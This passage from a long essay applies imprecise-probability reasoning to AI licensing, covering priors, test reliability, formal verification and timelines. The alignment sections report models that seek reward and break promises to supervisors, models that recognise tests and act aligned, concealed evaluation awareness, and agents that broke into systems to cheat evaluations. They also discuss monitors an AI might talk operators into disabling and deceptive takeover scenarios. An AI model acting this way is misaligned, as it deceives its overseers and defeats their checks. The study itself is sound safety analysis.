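which gives μ = (0.85ν + 350)/0.15. The starting probability, μ/(μ + ν), is below 90% as long as ν is above 700. With ν at 1,000, μ is 8,000. This prior starts at about 89%, inside the limits, and falls only to 8,500/10,000, or 85%. For a million flips, half of them heads, multiply both numbers by 1,000 and the answer is again 85%.

The theorem generalises the example to any starting limits and any record of flips. For every probability strictly between the limits, some beta distribution starts within the limits and gives exactly that probability after updating on the flips. Each of these priors would eventually approach the truth, but the range across all of them never becomes narrower than the starting limits.

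Vallinder's suggested alternative, requiring that neither μ nor ν be more than m times the other, fails for the same reason. If m is 9, the prior with 8,000 and 1,000 passes because its ratio is 8. This restriction only keeps the starting probability between 1/(m + 1) and m/(m + 1), here 10% and 90%, and the theorem already covers limits of that kind.

The limit on μ + ν mentioned earlier does work, because it excludes the priors Bradley calls stubborn, those with many imaginary flips. With a limit of 10, an initial range of 0–100% narrows to 49.5–50.5% after the 1,000 flips.

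### Tests that sometimes miss

The same limit would help a regulator who tests earlier systems of one type in containment. Here μ counts imaginary failures and ν counts imaginary passes. If μ + ν is at most 2 and the starting probabilities range from 0 to 1, the highest probability of catastrophe after n clean tests is 2/(2 + n). This probability falls below the 1% threshold after 199 tests. In the earlier version of this example, each prior put all its weight on one fixed chance, which is equivalent to infinitely many imaginary tests.

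This assumes that the tests never miss. Piatti, Zaffalon and colleagues (2009) show how much depends on this assumption in *Limits of Learning about a Categorical Latent Variable under Prior Near-Ignorance*. They study *near-ignorance*, in which the probability of the outcome of interest can range from 0 to 1 but some other probabilities have tighter limits. The set of beta distributions is an example. If a coin lands heads with probability p, the chance of one head and one tail in the next two flips is 2p(1 − p), which never exceeds 1/2, so no beta distribution gives that result a probability above 1/2.

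In one of their cases, doctors want to know what share of a population has a disease, and they have a test whose error rates they know exactly. If both error rates are above zero, however small, the range of probabilities that the next person is ill stays at 0 to 1 after any number of results. This holds even with a fixed value of μ + ν, because the set contains priors arbitrarily close to certainty that everyone is ill. Someone with such a prior can attribute every negative result to test error. A thousand errors in a row may be very improbable, but for any number of negative results, the set contains a prior confident enough to explain them all as errors. With a single, moderate prior, a tiny error rate would hardly matter.

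Piatti and colleagues also show that, with this set, the highest probability for an outcome falls only when someone observes a result that would have been impossible under that outcome. A regulator with such a set could therefore learn that systems are safe only by using a test that never passes a dangerous one.

The table gives the number of clean tests that would bring every prior below 1%. Its last column assumes a test that passes 5% of catastrophic systems and raises no false alarms.

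| Highest starting probability | Limit on μ + ν | Tests needed if the test is perfect | Tests needed if it misses 5% |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 100% | 2 | 199 | No number is enough |
| 99% | 2 | 197 | 207 |
| 25% | 2 | 49 | 51 |
| 25% | 10 | 241 | 253 |
| 25% | None | No number is enough | No number is enough |

Learning requires removing priors with extreme starting points when tests can miss what they look for, as AI safety tests surely can, although Bradley says that removing such priors is neither sufficient nor necessary. The exact cut-off makes little difference here, since raising the highest starting probability from 99% to 99.99% adds only two tests to the 207. But for a forecast about one system, the same change would multiply the required likelihood ratio by about 100.

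Piatti and colleagues report preliminary experiments in which learning became possible again once they kept priors some minimum distance from certainty. They see justifying this distance as the main problem, because the choice is arbitrary. They also note that people have used near-ignorance sets successfully in practice, usually by treating their observations as perfect, but they cannot explain why this works.

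### Whether ignorance should be able to last for ever

Joyce accepts the result for the coin: "You cannot learn anything in cases of pronounced ignorance." To learn from flips, a person needs some prior view about what flips indicate, and Joyce thinks someone who knows nothing about the coin has none. This is consistent with Joyce's reason for using credal sets, which is that a person who states a single probability claims more than the evidence supports. A person who left out the stubborn priors would also be claiming more than it supports.

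Vallinder replies that anyone who reasons this way can learn almost nothing. Before they have any evidence, they can't exclude any probability for a claim that could be true or false, so its range is 0 to 1. They could narrow the range by learning an objective chance, noticing a physical symmetry or deferring to an expert. But to rely on a coin's symmetry, they must already be fairly confident that, say, the time of day doesn't affect how it lands, and to defer to an expert, they must already be fairly confident that the person is one. Those judgements also start with a range of 0 to 1, so the range for the original claim stays there unless the evidence logically implies that the claim is true or that it is false.

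Rinard (2013), in *Against Radical Credal Imprecision*, gives two further arguments. In one, an urn holds a million marbles, all green except for one white, and a second urn holds marbles of unknown colours. Anyone should be more confident of drawing green from the first urn. Every prior in a credal set must reflect this, so each must give green from the second urn a probability below 999,999 in a million. The range of probabilities for green from the second urn is therefore narrower than 0 to 1, even with no evidence about its contents.

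Rinard's other argument uses an urn in which either all the marbles are green or only a tenth are. Someone draws four billion marbles, replacing each one, and all are green. If their probability for "all green" initially ranged from 0 to 1, it still does, and they can't even say that hypothesis is more likely than the other. Refusing to favor it after those draws is hard to see as modesty about the evidence.

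The reasoning of the million-marble urn would allow a regulator to exclude priors of 99.9999% or more that an untested system is catastrophic. A forecast would then need a likelihood ratio of about 99 million to meet the requirement. Reassurances from nine forecasters, each with a ratio of 9, would together exceed that if their errors were independent.

Another philosopher, Sarah Moss, responds to inertia by constraining the credal set as a whole. In the committee comparison, this is a rule about the committee's overall make-up, and it need not make any one member unacceptable. Bradley answers that, for the coin, limiting μ + ν is enough to prevent inertia, and that each prior passes or fails this test individually. The individual test is easier for a regulator to apply, because the regulator can ask each expert the same question.

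Bradley agrees with Joyce that someone ignorant enough to take every possible prior seriously should not expect to learn, since under some of those priors each head makes tails more likely on the next flip. But a person who knows that the flips come from one coin under the same conditions is not that ignorant. Bradley treats the upper limit on μ + ν as a matter of how much risk of error someone will accept in order to learn faster. Castro and Hart had argued that anyone who objects to arbitrary probabilities must keep every prior the evidence allows, and they could object that this limit is arbitrary too. A public body can at least state its chosen limit in advance and give reasons for it.

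Inertia may have another drawback. Xu (2025) argues in *Belief inertia and awareness-evidence commutativity* that inertia allows a person's beliefs to depend on whether they became aware of a possibility before or after they obtained the evidence. Two regulators with the same test results could then disagree about a system only because one thought of a certain kind of failure before seeing the results and the other thought of it afterwards. Xu finds this hard to accept, and regulators would have trouble defending it at a licensing hearing.

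A different response keeps all the priors and attaches weights to them, so evidence can shift the weights even if the range doesn't change. Hibshman and Weninger (2021), in *Higher Order Imprecise Probabilities and Statistical Testing*, extend this idea to credal sets about credal sets. They conjecture, with some support from simulations, that confidence at the highest level settles into an even spread over the original set. A regulator that averaged over such a spread from 0.1% to 25% would no longer be using maximin. It would have a single prior of about 12.6%, and a ratio of about 14 would be enough for a licence.

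Joyce's position seems to me the most consistent but the least usable. A regulator has to either grant a license or withhold it, and under maximin, a probability range that always stays at 0 to 1 means withholding it forever. Vallinder concedes that any view that avoids this inertia goes beyond the evidence to some extent. The better test for a pessimistic prior is therefore whether its holder can describe evidence, obtainable at least in principle, that would bring the probability below the action threshold.

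### Building a set for AI risk

A regulator can use the lowest and highest probabilities that experts state as its limits. This method is simple and transparent, but under maximin it gives the most pessimistic expert a veto. Asking more experts can raise the highest estimate but never lower it, so consulting more widely tends to make the regulator more cautious. Using group medians avoids this problem but ignores views that some experts hold. The concerned group's median was 25%, so at least half its members gave that figure or a higher one.

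Rinard objects that any exact endpoint is arbitrary, because no sharp line separates the probabilities a person takes seriously from the rest. Maximin makes this problem worse because it makes the decision depend on the endpoint. In practice, though, the regulator only needs to know whether the highest prior is low enough for its evidence to justify a licence. With the better forecaster, whose ratio is 45, a reassurance is enough if the highest prior is below about 31%. The regulator has to decide whether to take a prior of 31% seriously, but it doesn't have to choose between 20% and 25%, because a reassurance would justify a licence at either.

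A stated probability also leaves out how much the expert would revise it in response to evidence. Suppose two experts each give a type of system a 25% chance of catastrophe, one with μ + ν equal to 2 and the other with 1,000. After 100 clean tests, the first expert's estimate falls to about 0.5% and the second's to about 23%. A survey of today's probabilities alone can't distinguish these experts, but researchers could do so by also asking what probability each would give after 100 clean tests.

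Instead of surveying experts, the regulator could include every prior that the evidence has not refuted. Nobody could then accuse it of ignoring a danger. But Vallinder's argument applies in full to this set. A regulator who used this set consistently would also refuse pesticides, bridges and anything else that might conceivably cause a disaster, so the method gives no reason to treat AI as a special case.

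Hill's nested sets offer a compromise by using wider sets of priors for decisions with higher stakes. Suppose the regulator uses priors from 0.1% to 5% for small decisions and from 0.1% to 99% for the largest. The trial licence described earlier has a lowest expected payoff of 0.09 over the narrow set, so the regulator grants it without a forecast. For a full licence, the regulator uses the wide set and needs a forecast with a likelihood ratio above 9,801 to grant it.

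One could object that this counts the stakes twice, since the loss of 99 already raises the required ratio. With a loss of 9,999, widening the set from a top prior of 25% to one of 99% would raise that ratio from 3,333 to nearly 990,000. Defenders can reply that the size of a loss and the confidence needed to risk it are separate matters. Courts, for instance, require stronger proof to imprison someone than to make them pay a debt. This is fair, but it doesn't determine how wide each set should be. If the widest set extends to 100%, forecasts again have no value for the decisions that matter most.

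### Belief and plausibility

Lohn proposes asking experts for more than a probability. Each expert divides their confidence into three shares that add up to 1: certainty that a catastrophe will happen (C), certainty that it will not (N), and ignorance (I). *Belief* is C, the strength of the evidence for catastrophe. *Plausibility* is C + I, which is whatever the evidence against catastrophe leaves open. For the half-seen die, the shares are 1/6, 2/6 and 3/6. Lohn recovers an ordinary probability by ignoring the third share:

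probability = C / (C + N)

Very different states of mind can therefore produce the same probability. Shares of 0.25 for catastrophe, 0.75 against it and 0 uncommitted give 25%, and so do shares of 0.001, 0.003 and 0.996. An expert with the first set thinks they know enough to settle the odds, while one with the second has almost no evidence either way. Lohn adds that some people who say "25%" may mean a belief of 0.25 with no evidence against catastrophe, which would make its plausibility 1.

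For a single expert, a maximin regulator could treat belief and plausibility as the lower and upper ends of a range of priors. The table shows the likelihood ratio a reassuring forecast would then need. The last two rows are Lohn's illustration of how sceptical and concerned experts could have the same belief even though their probabilities differ by a factor of 250.

| C, N and I | Probability | Plausibility | Ratio needed |
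| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.25, 0.75, 0 | 25% | 25% | 33 |
| 0.001, 0.003, 0.996 | 25% | 99.7% | About 32,900 |
| 0.0005, 0.4995, 0.5 (sceptic) | 0.1% | About 50% | About 99 |
| 0.0005, 0.0015, 0.998 (concerned) | 25% | 99.85% | About 65,900 |

Surprisingly, the expert in the sceptic's row, who puts the risk at 0.1% but admits to being half ignorant, makes the regulator three times as demanding as a confident expert who puts it at 25%. Lohn expects that high ignorance about AI may produce alarming plausibility figures and lead to more aggressive policy. Maximin could also give experts who want a system licensed a reason to hide what they don't know.

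Combining the beliefs of several experts adds another difficulty. Lohn considers two experts, one 15% certain of catastrophe and the other 20% certain. If the rest is ignorance, their combined belief is 0.32 and their combined plausibility is 1. If they instead assign the rest to "no catastrophe", they contradict each other 29% of the time. Yager's rule treats this conflict as ignorance, which gives a plausibility of 0.32. Dempster's rule, used here to merge testimony, redistributes the conflict among the other possibilities, which gives a plausibility of 0.042.

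A regulator that used the merged plausibility as its highest prior could get 4.2%, 32% or 100% from the same two experts. Both rules assume the experts have independent evidence. For experts who have read the same articles, Lohn recommends logarithmic pooling, which works more like an average.

Lohn accepts that these figures are as hard to check as probabilities, and that experts have had less practice at giving them. The figures may be most useful for deciding what to investigate. If an expert puts most of their confidence in the third share, the regulator can ask what information is missing and whether any test could provide it.

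## What evidence about alignment could exclude the worst case

An AI system is *aligned* if it pursues what its developers intend. The pessimist's worst case is a system that looks aligned, gets its licence and then causes a catastrophe. Whether evidence excludes that case or only makes it less probable depends partly on who evaluates it. The table gives the likelihood ratio that reassuring evidence must exceed to bring every prior below the action threshold.

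| Most pessimistic prior | Threshold 0.1% | Threshold 1% | Threshold 5% |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 10% | 111 | 11 | 2.1 |
| 25% | 333 | 33 | 6.3 |
| 50% | 999 | 99 | 19 |

A test result with a ratio of 45 is possibility-excluding in five of these nine cells and probability-shifting in the other four. Two regulators could share a top prior of 25% and read the same result, yet it would exclude the worst case only for the one with the higher threshold. Whether a result excludes the worst case also depends on what the regulator already knows. One reassuring result with a ratio of 9 doesn't exclude it at a prior of 25%, but two independent ones do. Evidence excludes the worst case for everyone only if that evidence could not occur if the worst case were true.

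Most evidence is weaker than that, because a dangerous system might produce it too. As with the test that might be broken, the chance that a dangerous system passes has to be below about 3% to exclude a 25% prior, even if safe systems always pass.

### Clean test records

If a system has probability p of a dangerous failure on each independent trial, its chance of getting through n trials without one is (1 − p)ⁿ. When p is 1%, this chance drops below 5% after 299 trials, so about 300 trials without a dangerous failure bound the failure rate below 1% at 95% confidence. Bounding it below one in a million takes about 3 million such trials.

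A 95% bound is less than the licensing regulator needs. A flawless system always passes and a system with a 1% failure rate passes 5% of the time, which is a ratio of 20. Reaching a ratio of L takes about

n = ln(L) / p

clean trials. For a failure rate of 1%, that means 348 trials to overcome a 25% prior and 915 to overcome a 99% prior. Extreme pessimism is therefore fairly cheap to overcome by testing, because each clean trial multiplies the ratio. Rare failures are the expensive part, since a rate 10,000 times lower needs 10,000 times as many trials.

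Catastrophic failures would have to be very rare indeed. If a system performs a billion tasks a year and any of them could go catastrophically wrong, keeping the yearly risk below 1% requires a failure rate below about one in 100 billion. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, faced the same difficulty with software for aircraft and trains. They show that if an observer with no prior view sees a program run for a time t₀ without failing, the probability that it runs for a further time t is

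t₀ / (t₀ + t)

The program therefore has an even chance of running without failure for as long again. For 99% confidence that it will survive a year of use, the observer needs 99 years of running without failure, or 99 copies doing so for a year if their failures are independent. An observer with stronger prior beliefs needs less testing, but then most of the confidence comes from those beliefs. To conclude from only a thousand hours of testing that the median time to failure is a million hours, the observer must more or less believe it before the test.

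Fixing each failure as it appears doesn't solve the problem. Littlewood and Strigini give test records from a command and control system whose developers did this. The total testing time was 22 times the expected time to the next failure after 40 failures, and 70 times after 130, because the common faults had gone and the rest were harder to find. A fix can also introduce a new fault, which is a particular worry with neural networks because retraining one to correct a single behaviour can change others. It is then unclear how much of the earlier clean record still applies.

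### The flaw that tests would miss

Reliability engineers have since developed *conservative Bayesian inference* for assessors who can state only part of a prior. The assessor writes down the part they can defend, considers every prior consistent with it, and uses the one that gives the worst posterior after the tests.

Suppose the regulator can defend only a 75% probability that the system has no catastrophic flaw. The other 25% covers flaws of any frequency. A common flaw would probably have shown up in testing, and an extremely rare one would probably stay hidden in use too. The worst case lies between them. If testing has lasted as long as the planned use, it is a flaw with about a 46% chance of staying hidden throughout testing, and the same chance of staying hidden in use. The posterior probability of catastrophe is then

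(0.25 × 0.46 × 0.54) / (0.75 + 0.25 × 0.46) = about 7%

This is well above the threshold. The next table shows how much clean testing would bring the worst posterior below 1%.

| Prior probability of a catastrophic flaw | Clean testing needed, as a multiple of planned use |
| --- | --- |
| 25% | 11 |
| 50% | 28 |
| 90% | 110 |
| 99% | 262 |
| 100% | No amount is enough |

The method updates each prior in a very large credal set separately. It avoids belief inertia only because every prior in the set gives some fixed probability to there being no flaw. That probability has to come from knowledge of how the system works rather than from testing, because a system with a rare enough flaw would have the same clean test record.

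A system's design can reduce how much of this knowledge the regulator needs. Littlewood and John Rushby studied systems in which a simple component, possibly free of flaws, guards a complex one. *Littlewood and Rushby’s Approach Through Specialist Architecture* explains that nobody is likely to know such a system's true failure probability, but that assessors can use a simple formula, based on its architecture, to work out what they can reasonably believe. The probability of disaster is at most the probability that the complex component fails multiplied by the probability that the guard has any flaw, provided that doubts about the two components are independent. If an AI system has a 25% chance of attempting something catastrophic, a shutdown monitor with less than a 4% chance of being flawed would bring the risk below 1%. However, unlike aircraft software, an AI system might persuade its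 operators to switch the monitor off.

### Machine-checked proof

Proof is the obvious way to show that a simple monitor has no flaws, because it covers every possible input, whereas testing covers only the inputs someone tries. Proof-checking programs such as Lean and Rocq accept a proof only if each step follows from the stated definitions and axioms. In 1993, Littlewood and Strigini thought proof might eventually give "practically complete" assurance for small, well-understood problems, but they knew of no case where it already did.

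One real example, cited by Tolmach and Klaus (2026) in *The proof is in the spec*, is seL4, the core of an operating system, whose 8,700 lines of code have a machine-checked proof that they meet their specification for every input. That proof took experts years, but AI has since made such work much faster. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) reports that its model Claude proved security properties of the compiled code of 123 open-source libraries. According to OpenNET's *Anthropic is developing a technique for formal verification of existing software using AI* (2026), Claude proved that no input of up to 64 megabytes could crash the programs it checked, and found hundreds of bugs that earlier automated testing had missed. The proofs fill about 180 million lines and apply to code compiled for one family of processors, RISC-V. *From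 Patching Bugs to Proving Them Gone*, by the British government research agency ARIA, describes a benchmark of more than 12,000 specifications on which off-the-shelf models wrote verified code 82%, 44% or 27% of the time, depending on the proof language.

These proofs strictly exclude possibilities for the properties they cover, but their weakness is the specification. Tolmach and Klaus, whose company does verification work, argue that now that proofs are easier to produce, the hard part is deciding what to prove and checking that the formal model matches the real program. They describe a test in which researchers asked Claude for a formal model of part of Etcd, a distributed database. Claude returned essentially the textbook version of Etcd's algorithm, which passed every check but had little to do with Etcd itself. Such specifications from leading AI models scored close to 100% for syntax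 but about 46% for agreement with the actual code.

A wrong specification can be hard to notice because the proof is still valid. *FaithformBench* (2026), a benchmark by Cornish and colleagues, tests systems that translate ordinary mathematics into formal statements. One translator was given the false step "3ˣ = 5, so 3ˣ⁺² = 51" (the right answer is 45) and declared x to be a whole number. No whole number satisfies 3ˣ = 5, so anything can be proved from that premise, including the false step. All the specially trained translators often silently corrected errors in this way, while general-purpose models did so much less. In an example from *The Faithfulness Gap* (2026), swapping two phrases turns the theorem that a continuous function reaches a maximum into the trivial statement that every value is at least as large as itself, and a proof checker accepts both.

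Even careful human teams leave gaps. Gunton describes a project that used Lean to verify components of a virtual machine for cryptographic proofs, and lists its limitations, some known at the time and others discovered only later.

Nobody has formally stated the claim "this system will not cause a catastrophe", so nobody can prove it. A formal statement would have to cover what the system might learn, how people would respond to it and which outcomes count as catastrophic. In the debate over *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety*, a defender of formal verification replies that scientists are already putting their physical models into Lean, a proof assistant. That may help with hazards such as a dangerous chemical reaction, but it helps much less with a system that causes harm by persuading people.

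Proof therefore seems most useful for closing off particular routes to catastrophe. Suppose that, of a 25% probability of catastrophe, 20 percentage points involve an AI breaking out through software flaws and 5 involve it manipulating people. Perfectly verified software would lower the risk to 5% at best, because a system that couldn't use one route might try the other. To get below 1%, the regulator would need the combined risk from all unverified routes to be less than one percentage point. AI's gains in 2026 make it affordable to close many more software routes, but they don't show how much risk the remaining routes carry.

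### Good behaviour under observation

Proof can't cover a system's motives, so evidence about them has to come from its behavior or its internal workings. The main difficulty with this evidence is that a misaligned system may pass a test precisely because it is being tested.

*Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) measured reward-seeking in versions of OpenAI's o3 model. Developers train such models by reinforcement learning, in which an automated grader scores the model's outputs and training strengthens whatever scores well. A model might learn to do what its developers want or, if it is reward-seeking, what it expects the grader to reward. The two look identical as long as the grader rewards what the developers want.

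To separate them, the researchers trained two copies of the same model on invented documents, such as news articles and academic papers. In one copy's documents, the grader rewarded completing tasks by any means, while OpenAI's leadership wanted honesty. The other copy's documents reversed these preferences. Both copies then faced a task that they could complete only by breaking an explicit promise to a supervisor. The table shows how often they broke it. Each figure is based on roughly 300 trials.

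| Version of o3 | Grader rewards finishing the task | Grader rewards honesty |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Early in training | 40% | 24% |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% |

The late version's honesty depended heavily on the grader's apparent preferences. Across 14 coding evaluations with more neutral choices, such as which style of loop to write, the models' tendency to side with the grader also rose on average during training. These versions had no safety training, so the figures don't describe any publicly available product. As a check, Højmark and colleagues applied the method to a different model and to a version of it that a separate research group had trained to cheat on tests. The average shift towards the grader's preferences was 33 percentage points in the original and 86 in the cheating version. The cheating version should show the larger shift if the method measures what they intend.

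The promise experiment also gives a rough idea of how much evidence an ordinary honesty test provides. Suppose a reliably honest model would keep its promise 99% of the time. A model like the late version of o3 would keep it 91% of the time if it thought the grader rewarded honesty, so a kept promise would have a likelihood ratio of 0.99/0.91, or about 1.1. If the model thought the grader rewarded finishing the task, it would keep the promise only 13% of the time, and the ratio would be about 7.6. In that case, two kept promises in separate trials would give a ratio of about 58, enough to exclude the possibility that the model is like late o3 if its prior probability was 25%.

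That only works if the model believes the invented documents. Højmark and colleagues give examples of models recognising a conflict between grader and user as a test and picking the answer that looks aligned. The researchers chose these examples as illustrations, so they don't show how common this is. If a misaligned model has more than about a 3% chance of recognising the whole setup as a test, no number of trials can bring the ratio above 33. *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026), a shorter account of the same work, warns that a good score on an alignment test may no longer distinguish aligned models from ones that will behave badly in new situations.

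### Looking inside the model

Interpretability research examines a model's internal activity to work out what the model is doing, and could in principle detect misalignment that behaviour conceals. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that trains one model to describe a target model's internal activity in words and another to reconstruct the activity from the description. A description scores well only if it preserves the information in the activity. Before the release of Claude Opus 4.6, the method revealed cases in which Claude apparently believed it was being evaluated but didn't say so. Goodfire's *Models know when they’re reward hacking* (2026) reports an internal signal that accompanies cheating for reward, and detectors that pick it up in real time.

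These tools make it harder for a misaligned model to pass, but nobody has shown that they make it hard enough. In *Interpretability team priorities update*, Lindsey (2026) writes that Anthropic's researchers have moved from trying to understand neural networks completely to work that can improve safety within 6 to 18 months. Their tools already contribute to monitoring, but Lindsey doesn't consider them reliable enough to be a primary line of defence. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, from December 2025, announced a similar change at Google DeepMind. These changes make it less likely that inspection will exclude the worst case, because a complete account of a model's mechanisms might have shown that it has no hidden goal, but a detector's failure to find one doesn't show that none exists.

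Tests on deliberately misaligned models can at least measure how often the detectors fail. Anthropic's *Alignment Science Blog* describes a study in which pre-deployment audits could catch a model trained to sabotage the company openly. Auditors would have to catch 99 out of 99 such models to show, with 95% confidence, that they miss fewer than 3%. For a regulator with a 99% prior, they would need to catch nearly 30,000 without a miss. The result would apply only to saboteurs like those tested, and a model that hides its intentions is presumably harder to catch.

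The detection rate may also fall as models improve. Lindsey reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, which leaves less reasoning for a monitor to read. The UK AI Security Institute's *Technical primer* (2026) warns that some of the most useful monitoring techniques could become less effective as AI develops. A regulator therefore can't assume that an error rate measured on last year's system still holds for a new one.

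### Why past systems may not settle the next one

Epstein and Schneider describe an urn that also offers a way to think about evidence from earlier systems. One ball in the urn is fixed. For each draw, a new administrator who knows nothing about earlier draws chooses the other four, and the only rule is that at least one must be black and at least one white.

Before any draws, with even odds on the colour of the fixed ball, the probability that the next draw is black lies between 30% and 70%. If a long record of draws then shows that the fixed ball is black, the next urn could still contain two to four black balls, so the probability lies between 40% and 80%. The range has moved, but it is still 40 percentage points wide, and even unlimited data would not narrow it. If the same five balls had stayed in the urn, the range would have shrunk to a single figure. Epstein and Schneider don't regard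 the person with the changing urns as a poor learner, because that person has learned all that can be learned from the draws.

In AI, the fixed ball corresponds to what successive systems share, such as a training method, and the changing balls correspond to what differs, such as new abilities or being better at detecting when they are watched. Suppose each system's new features could add anything from 0 to 2 percentage points to its risk. Then even if every earlier system had a perfect record, the top of the range would still be 2%, and the regulator would have to hold. The regulator could narrow the range only by studying the new features directly or by requiring developers to change less at a time.

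Treating all AI systems as random draws from the same population gives an only slightly more optimistic answer. Littlewood and Strigini consider a development method that has succeeded n times in n attempts. If we start out ignorant of its success rate, the probability that it succeeds next time is (n + 1)/(n + 2). After ten safe generations of AI, the probability that the next one fails would still be about 8%, and it would take 99 safe generations to bring that below 1%. They regard even this as probably too favourable, because it assumes that the new product resembles the old ones, and software engineering has no accepted measure of resemblance.

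### The first critical attempt

Some pessimists think the most important difference between one future AI system and all its predecessors will be its ability to take control from humanity. Today's systems couldn't do so if they tried, so developers can observe their failures and correct them. A future system might succeed. If it is misaligned, nobody will be able to correct the mistake, and every earlier test will have been on systems that couldn't have taken control. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares made this a central argument of their 2025 book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*.

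The argument is that a system with hostile goals and enough understanding of its position would behave well until it could win. Good behaviour by weaker systems would then be almost as probable if the method produces misaligned systems as if it doesn't, so the likelihood ratio would be close to 1 however long the record. Mowshowitz (October 2026) takes a compatible view of the stakes in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, without making this argument. On that view, if the problems are within reach of Anthropic's present approaches, the company can probably manage them by running its operations well, but if they go well beyond that, "things look rather grim for everyone".

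The best reply is that abilities, including the ability to deceive, tend to grow gradually. Systems that hide their goals badly should therefore appear before any that hide them perfectly. Suppose that, if the training method produces misaligned systems, each of ten generations has an independent 30% chance of revealing the misalignment. The chance that none does is 0.7¹⁰, or about 2.8%. A clean record over ten generations would then have a likelihood ratio of about 35, just enough to exclude a worst case with a 25% prior. The critical attempt would still be the first of its kind, but it would be a smaller step from the systems before it.

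Redwood Research's *Risk from fitness-seeking AIs* finds that today's systems routinely take unintended actions to score well, such as training on the test set or playing down problems, though their misalignment is "still somewhat incoherent". Someone who believes in continuity would expect clumsy early failures like these, and researchers are studying them before the stakes become extreme.

The reply has two weaknesses. First, it requires each generation's chance of revealing misalignment to be nearly independent of the others'. If there is a 3% chance that misalignment, once present, stays hidden in every generation for a common reason, the ratio can't exceed about 33, however many generations there are. Second, it requires a record without failures. If early failures are informative, the ones developers have already seen are evidence of misalignment. A defender of continuity who treats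 past good behaviour as evidence about future systems has to treat past bad behaviour the same way.

In Littlewood and Strigini's account of gradual improvement, engineers can build very reliable machines by small steps if they leave each version in use long enough to gather a convincing record and understand how each change affects the whole. AI developers currently replace their models within months and can't predict all the effects of retraining. A regulator could require smaller changes and longer waits between them, which would strengthen the continuity argument.

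### Evidence against the optimists

The evidence could also exclude the low end of the range. An alarm with a ratio of just over 10 would lift the 0.1% prior above the 1% threshold, whereas bringing the 25% prior below it would take a ratio of 33. After such an alarm, every prior in the set would favour refusing the licence.

The incidents of 2026 are the natural candidates for such evidence. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) gives more detail on the four intrusions by Claude models mentioned earlier. The company had removed the models' safeguards against hacking for the tests, and in three cases a misconfigured test environment had given them internet access. Anthropic blames two alignment problems as well as the misconfiguration, namely motivated reasoning and a willingness to do harm in pursuit of a narrow task. Goodfire describes a more striking case in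 July, in which hundreds of OpenAI agents broke into the AI company Hugging Face to find out how to get away with cheating on an evaluation.

These incidents rule out the claim that current training reliably keeps models within the limits their developers set. They are weaker evidence about catastrophe, because clumsy systems running without safeguards might well behave this way even if their successors turn out to be safe. Suppose such incidents had a 90% chance of occurring if the licensed system will cause a catastrophe and a 50% chance if it won't. The likelihood ratio is 1.8, which raises the 0.1% prior to only about 0.2%.

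Finding that a model had passed every audit while concealing a goal would be much stronger evidence. If the chance of this were 50% where the methods are failing and 2% where they work, the likelihood ratio would be 25, and the 0.1% prior would rise to about 2.4%. Someone who still put the system's chance of catastrophe at 0.1% would have to explain why they had expected the audits to fail.

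## What evidence about timelines could exclude the extremes

Timelines are easier to test than forecasts of human extinction, which nobody can score in time to use the score. A *timeline* is a forecast of when AI will reach a stated milestone, such as doing all the work of an AI researcher. Each year that passes without the milestone is evidence against priors that put it very soon, and reaching it would be evidence against priors that put it decades away.

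### A 50% yearly chance and a 5% one

Suppose a regulator's credal set contains two priors for when a milestone will arrive. In any year, if the milestone has not already arrived, the fast prior gives it a 50% chance of arriving and the slow prior gives it a 5% chance. The table shows the probability of a run of years without the milestone under each prior.

| Years without the milestone | Fast prior | Slow prior | Ratio |
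| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 0.500 | 0.950 | 0.526 |
| 2 | 0.250 | 0.903 | 0.277 |
| 3 | 0.125 | 0.857 | 0.146 |
| 4 | 0.063 | 0.815 | 0.077 |

A pruning rule that keeps only priors that gave the observed outcomes at least a tenth of the probability the best predictor gave them drops the fast prior in the fourth year without the milestone. Bayes' rule alone would never lower the fast prior's yearly chance, which is fixed, like the chances in the containment example. Someone who began with equal trust in both priors would learn without discarding either. After four years without the milestone, their probability that it arrives in the coming year would fall from 27.5% to about 8%.

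Four years may be too long to wait. Suppose that preparing safeguards costs 1 at the start of each year until the milestone arrives, and that reaching it unprepared costs 10. The expected costs over the four years are then:

| | If the fast prior is right | If the slow prior is right |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Prepare from the start | 1.9 | 3.7 |
| Wait for the evidence | 9.4 | 1.9 |

If the fast prior is right, the milestone has a 94% chance of arriving within the four years, so a regulator who waits for evidence against that prior will probably be unprepared. The maximin regulator prepares because the worst-case loss is 3.7 with preparation and 9.4 without it. If the slow prior is right, preparing leads to a loss about 1.9 higher than waiting would have. After four years without the milestone, the regulator can drop the fast prior and stop preparing.

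A third prior might give the milestone a 1% chance in each of the first nine years and a 60% chance in the tenth, perhaps because the milestone depends on data centres that companies haven't built yet. Four years without the milestone have a probability of 0.96 under this prior, so it now fits the evidence better than the slow one. If the milestone still hasn't arrived by the start of the tenth year, this prior will still be ahead, and the regulator will have to take the 60% chance seriously. Waiting can exclude only priors that put the milestone earlier than now. It also doesn't expose forecasters who postpone their predictions every year, unless the regulator has kept a record of the original ones.

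### Which end is the worst case

Short timelines are the worst case for a plan to develop safeguards slowly. If the safeguards take five years, the milestone has a 97% chance of arriving before they are ready under the fast prior and a 23% chance under the slow one.

Long timelines are the worst case for early restrictions that cause continuing losses. A restriction that causes a loss of 1 unit a year until the milestone arrives causes an average total loss of 2 units under the fast prior and 20 under the slow one. Excluding the longest timelines therefore strengthens the case for restricting AI early, while excluding the shortest strengthens the case for taking time over safeguards.

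If restrictions slow AI development, a year without the milestone is weaker evidence against the fast prior, because the restrictions may have caused the delay. A regulator that restricts AI because it might advance quickly may therefore never learn whether it would have done so without the restrictions.

### Long timelines that have already failed

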